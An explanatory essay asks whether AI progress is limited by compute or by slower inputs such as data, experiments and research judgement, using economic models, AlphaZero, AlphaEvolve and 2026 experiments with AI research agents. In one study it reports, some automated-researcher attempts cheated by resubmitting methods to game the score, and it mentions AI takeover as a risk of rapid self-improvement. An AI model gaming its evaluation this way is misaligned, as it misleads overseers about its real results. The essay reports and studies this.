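# Is AI progress limited mainly by computing power or by slower bottlenecks?

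## The inputs to AI progress and what it means for one of them to limit it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable when their developers train them with more computing power (compute), find better training methods, or give them better data to learn from. These improvements take chips, people, experiments and time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether compute or slower inputs set the speed of AI progress.

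Much of the disagreement concerns what happens once AI systems take over AI research. According to Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if AI systems speed up the research that improves them, society could pass from human-level to superintelligent AI within months or a few years, too quickly to prepare for dangers such as an AI takeover. Forecasters who think AI progress goes as fast as computing power allows have reason to take that scenario seriously, while those who think it is limited by data, experiments or calendar time will expect slower progress, even if AI becomes a very good researcher.

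### I. J. Good's argument and its missing premise

The scenario goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

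Good (1962) gives an earlier version that involves more hardware. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. Its makers would school it, explain how it was built, and have it design a successor that was both bigger and much cheaper to run for its size. Good moves directly from this step to an explosive development in science, but the larger machine would need more parts than the old one, and somebody would have to make them.

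In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the 1965 argument premise by premise. He identified its most crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, and a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, even an endless series of designers ends up only about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he leaned towards thinking that the thesis would hold. He pointed out that the fairly small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

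Even if true, the proportionality thesis is not enough for Good's argument, because it concerns only the capacity to design. The argument also needs the unstated premise that nothing else holds the process back. A better designer produces a better machine only if it has enough chips, test results, data and time. Chalmers did consider resource shortages, and remarked that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something like energy. He expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines.

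The missing premise is easiest to see in a variant that Chalmers calls the speed explosion. He quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement. Computing speed, the essay assumes, doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AI systems are the designers, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, at the end of which speed is infinite. (Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers himself put little trust in hardware trends: in 2010 he saw finding the right algorithms as the biggest bottleneck.)

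This calculation assumes that only thinking takes time. If 18 of the original 24 months instead go to thinking and six to making and testing the chips, and faster thinking does nothing to shorten those six, the intervals between doublings become 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and continue to shrink towards six. Computing speed would still double roughly twice a year, but it would never become infinite, because making and testing the chips would still take six months each time.

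Several terms in this debate are easily confused. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, observe that people use *recursive self-improvement* inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly every technology, and others only to one that has fully automated its own improvement. A workable middle definition is that AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is stricter and means that capabilities grow ever faster while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. An *intelligence explosion* is a period of rapid, accelerating AI progress driven by AI itself, although Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth to infinity in finite time. A *software intelligence explosion* would come from better software alone, on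 a fixed stock of chips.

A coding assistant that saves AI researchers an hour a week already counts as recursive self-improvement, without full automation of AI research or an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good said would "unquestionably" follow. It would not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if the feedback loop ran into a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity holds progress back however much the other inputs grow.

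The question has recently become less speculative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical opinion piece, discusses Good's passage alongside a report that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR attributed most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. The missing premise is again that progress on work a program can grade automatically will carry over to the other things a self-improving system would have to do, and Salvaggio replies that it need not.

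### The inputs and how they combine

Compute can be measured in chips and the time they run, or in arithmetic operations. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, and it exceeds training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Inference compute runs finished models, whether to answer customers' questions or to write code for the next experiment.

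Research labour is the work of building systems, running tests and interpreting the results. It includes research judgement, which is skill in choosing worthwhile questions, methods and experiments. People in the field often call this taste. Data is the text, code, worked problems and human ratings that a model learns from. Elapsed time is an unusual input because nobody can buy it outright. Extra chips may shorten a training run, but they can't shorten a six-month study of how customers use a product.

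Cunningham and colleagues arrange most of these inputs into a loop centred on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs only 1,000 chips to do what used to take 2,000 chips the same length of time, efficiency has doubled. In the simplest version of their model, capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling either one has the same effect, and data is a further input. Efficiency improves through research, which requires human labour, experimental compute and, increasingly, AI systems that run on inference compute. More efficient methods produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research that improves efficiency. In a slower loop, revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data.

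Compute has two roles in this loop, which causes some confusion. Chips run the automated researchers, so more chips allow more researchers. Chips also run the researchers' experiments. Someone who believes that compute governs AI progress may therefore predict an explosion, because the number of chips grows quickly and each can do the work of human researchers. Or they may deny that software alone could produce an explosion, because a million automated researchers on today's chips would compete for the computing power to run their experiments.

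The strength of the feedback loop depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input when the other inputs stay the same. If one per cent more researchers speed up discovery by 0.4 per cent, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays at 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by about 32 per cent.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. The world's stock of AI chips is a fair example. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months and will grow 36-fold over three years if the rate holds. Growth accelerates only if the percentage itself rises.

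Elasticities give an exact condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on how much the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency rises when the level of efficiency is one per cent higher. If the gain rises by less than one per cent, the growth rate falls over time. If it rises by exactly one per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates. The total effect on the gain has two parts. The first is direct, since existing methods can make new ones easier or harder to find. The second comes through AI, and its size is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of research speed with respect to capability.

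In an invented example, the direct part is 0.3, capability rises one for one with efficiency, and one per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth fades. If the last figure were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total would be 1.1, enough for acceleration. A bottleneck shrinks that figure, an elasticity, as AI improves. Each improvement speeds up research by less, because researchers are waiting for something that better AI does not provide. Acceleration that meets the condition today can therefore fade later.

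### What "limited mainly by compute" can mean

People who say AI progress is "limited mainly by compute" may mean that growth in compute explains most of the progress so far, that adding compute would currently help more than adding anything else, or that progress would stop without more compute. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

A hypothetical laboratory has multiplied its training compute by 1,000 over five years, while better methods have made its algorithms ten times as efficient. The combined gain is 10,000, or four factors of ten, and three of those came from compute, so compute explains most of the laboratory's past progress. But the laboratory has now used up the good problems on which it can train its models. Doubling its chips would mostly mean repeating old exercises, and a new batch of hard problems with reliable answers would help more.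 If chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, the staff could still find methods that get more out of the chips they have. In this example, compute explains most past progress, but more compute is not what would help most now, and progress could continue without it.

A second laboratory has used the same chips for five years, and all its progress has come from better methods. But each new method has needed a larger trial than the last, and the trials now keep every chip busy day and night. More compute would help this laboratory most, and without it progress would nearly stop. For both laboratories, inferring what limits progress now from what drove it in the past would give the wrong answer.

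Whether more compute would help most also depends on whether we compare equal percentage increases or equal spending. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that when a firm chooses its inputs to minimise cost, the elasticity of output to each input equals that input's share of spending. A laboratory that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on staff would then gain twice as much from one per cent more compute as from one per cent more staff. But one per cent more compute also costs twice as much, so an extra dollar would help equally on either input. Otherwise the laboratory would already have moved money from one to the other.

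### Complements, substitutes and ceilings

Whether progress would stop without more compute depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and having plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits progress.

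A common formula with a constant elasticity of substitution is

Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p).

Forethought applies it to AI research, with K for compute, L for the cognitive labour of people and AI systems, and Y for the pace at which AI software improves. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p). At p = 1, the inputs add up and replace each other perfectly. As p approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a). As p falls towards minus infinity, the pace depends more and more on the smaller input alone.

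If compute stays at its present amount while labour grows without limit, progress has a ceiling whenever p is negative. K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1, and the two inputs have equal weight. As L grows, L^p shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches (1/2)^(1/p), or 2^(−1/p). For p = −0.2 this is 2^5, or 32, so an unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, would speed up progress by at most 32 times. The ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace for p = −0.4 and twice today's pace for p = −1.

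Short of infinity, more labour on fixed compute raises the pace to these multiples of today's:

| p | Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
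| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the column for doubled labour, research runs at 1.41 times today's pace if there is no ceiling, and at 1.33 times if the ceiling is twice today's pace. Anyone estimating p for AI research from modest changes in staffing has to tell those two numbers apart, and then extrapolate over several factors of ten.

The ceiling is also less rigid than it looks. It limits the pace of progress, so at a ceiling of, say, 32, AI software keeps improving at 32 times today's speed and slows down only if new ideas get harder to find. The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute, so doubling compute raises it from 32 to 64. Finally, it depends on both p and the weight given to compute. Forethought assumes equal weights for simplicity, which gives a ceiling of 5.7 when p = −0.4. With a weight of one quarter on compute, the same p gives a ceiling of 32.

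The formula also helps to separate the claim that compute is the more useful input from the claim that it sets a ceiling on the pace. With equal weights, one per cent more of either input initially raises the pace by half a per cent, whatever the value of p. Yet if p = −0.4, labour alone can never lift the pace above 5.7. Once labour has grown a thousandfold, the elasticity of the pace to compute has risen from 0.5 to about 0.94, and compute has become by far the more useful input. If instead p = 0 and compute has a weight of 0.9, compute is much more useful than labour from the start, but there is no ceiling. Enough labour can achieve any pace, though each doubling takes 1,024 times as much labour.

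### Amdahl's law and the weakest link

Computer engineers have known a simple version of this limit since the 1960s. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that stays slow caps the speed-up of the whole. If the part that took a share f of the original time runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster.

The 24-month chip project described earlier has 18 months of thinking and six of manufacture and testing, so f is three quarters. Thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 7.8 months, making it about three times faster overall. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to just under 6.2 months. If thinking were instantaneous, the project would still take six months, a fourfold speed-up. Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula at p = −1, where the times for the two parts add, and its ceiling for equal parts is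 the 2 in the last row of the table. Values of p closer to zero describe work in which plentiful thinking can partly replace the slow step, for instance by choosing tests that need less of that step.

The same thing can happen inside AI software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary parts, where the total compute is the sum of what each part uses and AI helps to improve only one of them. Progress speeds up while that part's compute use falls, then stalls once the other part accounts for nearly all the compute. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a routine that already uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

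Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply the idea to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output in their model combines many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. They call this a "weak link" production function because the tasks with the least output hold down the total. They connect it to economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow productivity growth make up more and more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

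Suppose, in their equations, that machines do nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited quantity and that p is −1. Amdahl's law alone would give a tenfold gain, because only a tenth of the work is still slow. But the people whom machines have replaced can move into the remaining tasks, and having ten times as many workers on each raises output by another factor of ten. Output is then 100 times what it was with no automation. If machines do 99 per cent of tasks, it is 10,000 times. Output always has a ceiling, which rises as more tasks are automated, at a speed set by the tasks that are hardest to automate. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the result can be steady exponential growth rather than an explosion, even as automation nears completion. They add that the same considerations can prevent explosive growth when AI automates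 the production of ideas.

The result depends on some essential task resisting automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops a later model of this type. Balsinde (2026), reporting on a talk about it, describes one long-run scenario in which machines take over every task and growth tends towards infinity. Even then, something other than people might be the weak link in AI research, such as chips for experiments or the months that a test takes.

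Forethought questions whether AI research works like a chain. It argues that there may be several independent routes to better AI, such as learning from very small experiments, designing much better experiments, or building software around existing models so that they achieve more. Research would then move as fast as the best route, and a compute shortage would have to block every route to stop it. This seems right for a step that has a workaround, but it does not apply to a step that every route shares.

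In the wider economy, weak links have so far limited the gains from better computing. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so according to slides on the Jones–Tonetti model from Stanford (2026), an infinite amount of software would make people only about 2 per cent richer. This is Amdahl's law again (1/0.98 is roughly 1.02). The figure takes today's tasks as given and leaves out new uses people might find for infinite software, so it is probably too low. Still, the historical record also suggests that the gains are limited. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones notes that their users are not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, a slow step that matters a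 good deal for AI research.

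## Finding something worth searching and searching it

In Jones's example, a computer inverts the matrix and a person decides which matrix to invert. People who doubt that compute is the main limit on AI progress put most of their weight on the deciding. Their argument has five steps:

1. Much discovery is search, and a search needs a domain: a set of candidate solutions, a way to represent them, and an evaluator, which is the test, measurement or rule that scores each candidate.
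2. More compute speeds up search inside a domain.
3. Finding a domain where search pays off also takes insight, trial and error, measurement and feedback.
4. These inputs do not grow as fast as compute.
5. So compute alone is unlikely to set the pace of AI progress.

### What makes a domain feasible

A search domain is feasible if an affordable amount of search finds good solutions in it. In the simplest case, a program tries candidates at random. If one candidate in N is good and scoring each one costs c, the program needs N tries on average, so the search costs N × c on average. If one candidate in a million is good and each score costs a cent, the search costs $10,000. Chips that do ten times as much work per dollar cut that to $1,000. A representation that leaves out most of the bad candidates can cut the cost by far more, because it reduces N.

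How much the evaluator reveals about failures also matters. A combination lock with six dials has a million settings, and a thief may have to try them all if the lock only opens or stays shut. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, 60 tries are enough, so noticing the clicks helps the thief more than working 10,000 times faster would.

Whether a domain is feasible to search depends on the budget, so cheaper compute makes some domains feasible without any new idea. Cheaper compute does not help where nobody has found a way to score the candidates, or where nobody has thought of the domain.

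### AlphaZero and a ready-made domain

Chess had everything a search needs long before computers existed. The rules define the legal moves, the board is a natural representation, and checkmate decides the winner. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes what AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, achieved in chess by using a large amount of compute to learn from playing against itself.

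AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. The simulations yield improved move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules supply the true result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

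(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate them. A person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 5,000 years to play that many. After four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a world-champion program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The same algorithm, trained from scratch on shogi (Japanese chess), beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws.

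In chess, computing power produced skill within hours, though the designers supplied very little knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a grid-shaped encoding of the board and the moves, the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of games as what they supplied. The encoding mattered little, since a simpler way of representing moves gave almost the same result after slightly slower training.

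People had to find the search method AlphaZero used, which relies on simulated play. Earlier chess programs that used simulated play were much weaker than the standard ones, which search every line to a certain depth and assume best play by both sides. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions cancels out a neural network's errors, whereas the standard search tends to pass the largest error up to the final decision. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

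Only the method carried over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero could learn Go from scratch because Go, like chess, has exact rules and a winner.

### AlphaEvolve and an evaluator that people had to build

Most research problems have no built-in way to decide which solution is best. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs once someone has written a way to score them. The user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any candidate one or more numerical scores. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluation function runs and scores the resulting programs, and a database stores them. Later prompts include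 some of the earlier programs with their scores, so the models can build on what has worked.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. For 56 years, nobody had found a method for these matrices that needed fewer multiplications than Strassen's and also worked recursively on larger ones.

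Mathematicians have known since Strassen's work that each such method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, with one piece for each multiplication. The search relied on this correspondence, because a shorter sum gives a faster method and a program can check a sum exactly.

The DeepMind researchers still had to design a useful score. They ran each candidate program, which searches for short sums, from several random starting points. They then recorded the length of the shortest sum it found and the share of starts that reached that length. The share measures progress between record lengths, because a program that reaches 49 terms more reliably scores higher even before any program has reached 48. The researchers also rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers, so that an approximate answer could not pass as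 an exact one.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. The goal in these problems is to find an object that maximises or minimises some quantity, such as an arrangement in 11 dimensions in which as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one. Candidates are usually simple to score. Novikov and colleagues think searching for short construction rules works better when the solution is highly symmetric, and searching for tailored search programs works better when it isn't.

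Some AI research already fits this pattern. AlphaEvolve found faster code for training the language model it runs on. This was possible because a computer can time code automatically. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't be used for tasks that require manual experiments, because it needs an automatic score.

Google gives its customers advice that is close to the third step of the argument. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says that if a person must judge the quality of each solution, "AlphaEvolve cannot search on it". The main task is then to build a simulation or a substitute measure that produces a number. For matters of taste, Google Cloud recommends showing an expert pairs of solutions, recording which one the expert prefers, fitting a statistical model to predict those choices, and using that model as the evaluator. It warns against using a language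 model's direct rating as the score, because the rating is slow and noisy and the search soon produces solutions that exploit it.

Building an evaluator can take much longer than running one. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. They discovered many of their requirements only when early results violated them. This supports the claim that finding a feasible domain takes trial and feedback as well as compute. The work could still get faster, since a better model might anticipate more of the constraints or write the evaluator itself.

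### Sandberg's list and the reply from Loosemore and Goertzel

Forecasters were arguing about such limits well before these systems existed. The futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what most limits the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates:

- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, through experiments and interaction with an environment
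- the complexity of software
- the demand for hardware compared with the supply
- bandwidth
- delays due to the speed of light.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), responds to each of these possible limits. It argues that investment would rise sharply once a human-level AI existed, as it did for the Apollo programme. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. Needing a supercomputer for the first system would slow only the early stages, because hardware gets cheaper. Bandwidth and the speed of light would still allow an AI to think much faster than a human, since neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond.

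Gathering empirical information is the item closest to the present argument. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments may be hard to speed up, but they expect a clever experimenter to find quicker ways to learn the same thing. They also argue that research is plainly short of good scientists today, so if experiments were already going as fast as possible, research would have reached two independent limits at once, which they find implausible. They think more scientists would surely discover faster ways to experiment.

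Loosemore and Goertzel are probably right that experiments could go faster. But a laboratory that balances its spending between scientists and experimental capacity will usually be short of both, so it is no coincidence when both are scarce at once. It is also unclear how much faster experiments could go with better scientists. Their reply is consistent with a twofold gain or a thousandfold gain, and only the larger one would support an intelligence explosion. They also say that their picture of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that physical experiments do not become a significant constraint.

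Sandberg's list has no separate entry for choosing what to search. Loosemore and Goertzel start from an AI that is already qualified to work in an AI research laboratory and can think imaginatively about how to improve intelligent systems. Such an AI would already have research judgement, and its owners could copy it. Their reply is much stronger for an AI like that, because insight would grow with the number of copies.

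### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against relying on human insight. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on search or learning eventually overtook these systems as computation became cheaper.

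Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

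In these examples, methods that relied on computation beat methods built on knowledge about solutions, such as what a strong chess position looks like. The researchers already knew what would count as success, since a game has a winner and a speech recogniser's output can be compared with what the speaker said. The bitter lesson is thus mostly about how to search a domain once somebody has found it, and insight can still be a bottleneck in finding one. Sutton also writes that breakthroughs came when computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use"; finding that means took people some time.

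The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raises much the same point in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, where he reprints Sutton's essay and asks in what "problem-space" compute and general methods keep outperforming other approaches. He suggests that we may learn a different bitter lesson by finding the limits of that space and designing tools for problems outside it.

Sutton's history does weaken the argument in another way, because a single insight can produce a general method that works in many domains. Once AlphaZero's designers had a method for chess, they needed almost nothing new for shogi. Predicting the next word of a text, the task on which developers first train language models, is a much broader example. Almost any text can serve as the test, since the right answer is the word that comes next, and a model that gets good at this prediction learns some law, chemistry and programming. If a handful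 of such discoveries cover most of what matters, progress needs new insight only occasionally, and compute can determine how fast it goes the rest of the time.

Sutton's essay gives little evidence of how often AI research needs a new insight of this kind. All four of his examples are fields where a general method eventually worked, so they are little help in judging fields that still lack one. They also don't separate the wait for cheaper computation from the wait for a method. In Go, researchers were waiting for both during the same 20 years.

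### Letting AI choose what to search

Sutton wants the search for good approximations to be done "by our methods, not by us". This could extend to the choice of domain, since picking a question, a representation and an evaluator is also a kind of search, and AI might take it over.

AlphaEvolve already does a little of this. For many of its mathematical problems, it searched for programs that search for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, for instance 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a crude start and later ones at refining a nearly perfect solution, though no person had to plan that sequence.

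A search for search programs also needs an evaluator. In this case, the evaluator could score each program by whether that program found better solutions to the original problem. There is no similarly easy way to score a whole research direction. Researchers may learn only after months of work whether a question was worth asking, and even then they may disagree. In the meantime, they rely on research judgement.

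An AI could manage without judgement by following every direction to its end, but compute would then become the limit again, since testing 1,000 directions at 100 hours of computing each takes 100,000 hours. An AI with good judgement would discard most of the 1,000 before running anything. In both cases, insight would no longer be a separate input that only people can provide, and the claim that it grows more slowly than compute would be in doubt.

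### Agents with an open question and no score

Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether current AI systems have this judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to models that make predictions from tables. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' original authors graded the agents' work.

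The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for renting chips, and full access to the web. They did all the engineering and had no help with the research. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

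They rejected both papers anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had discarded their hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agent working on data shifts tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal would work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

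Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They had submitted their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Many of its criticisms matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they could have started again with a better experiment.

More compute would probably not have fixed these two papers, since the agents did not use what they had. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. But compute did make some difference. In trial runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and writing were much worse, though the agents failed in the same basic ways.

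A different system gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about data shifts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying hypotheses and had little left to properly test the one it chose. This agent did run out of compute, but partly because it budgeted badly.

The experiment covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its AI research abilities. The results show that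 a capable agent can fail for lack of judgement even when it has compute to spare, but not how often this happens or how long it will last.

### Agents with a measurable target

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

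For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the result. The agents shared their findings and a ranking of all methods.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

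(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that went from 40 to 70 per cent on a test had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results from each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so the agents had to improve on every test to score above zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would have given it one third.

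They did so for all ten failures. The highest-ranked method for each failure also beat the untrained model on another test the agents never saw, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. The failures became less common but did not disappear. For instance, in the runs Chen and colleagues used to compare versions of the system, the full version closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap on sycophancy.

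Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates its result somewhat.

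In a further test, 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that began from a direction the agent chose. The agents were choosing a starting point inside a domain that people had already built, so this doesn't show that research judgement is unnecessary. With a new score every hour or so, a poor start also does little harm.

People set up the search. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures, checked the tests, decided how to combine them and kept one test hidden. These choices mattered, because when the agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over to others. Despite the precautions, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by submitting the same method again to get a higher score by chance.

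Many alignment problems have no such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to check, so convincing work could contain serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research. They add that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make every evaluation slow.

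Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, but the evaluator may not explain the whole difference in their results, because the tasks differed in other ways too. Beating an untrained model and a set of untested human ideas is easier than writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept, and Chen and colleagues built their agents' working environment for the task. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same research question with and without a reliable score.

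### Whether the conclusion follows

The evidence for the first three steps is fairly good, at least for now. Compute produced rapid progress once AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve and Chen's agents had something to search and a way to score it. For AlphaEvolve and Chen's agents, people did considerable work to set that up.

It is less certain that the other inputs grow more slowly than compute. Experienced human researchers take years to train, so their number cannot keep up with the growing stock of AI chips for long, and some feedback from the physical world takes a fixed time to arrive. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so if they acquire good research judgement, the supply of insight could grow as fast as compute, or faster if the software that runs them also improves. The claim therefore depends on AI judgement staying poor, or on progress requiring feedback that better judgement cannot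 speed up.

Even if it holds, compute could be the main limit on progress for years while there is a backlog of domains worth searching. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 feasible domains and enough chips to search 100 of them at once. If its number of chips multiplies by 3.3 each year and its list of domains by 1.3, it will have enough chips to search every domain at once after about two and a half years. Until then, its progress depends mainly on compute, even though the first four steps are all true.

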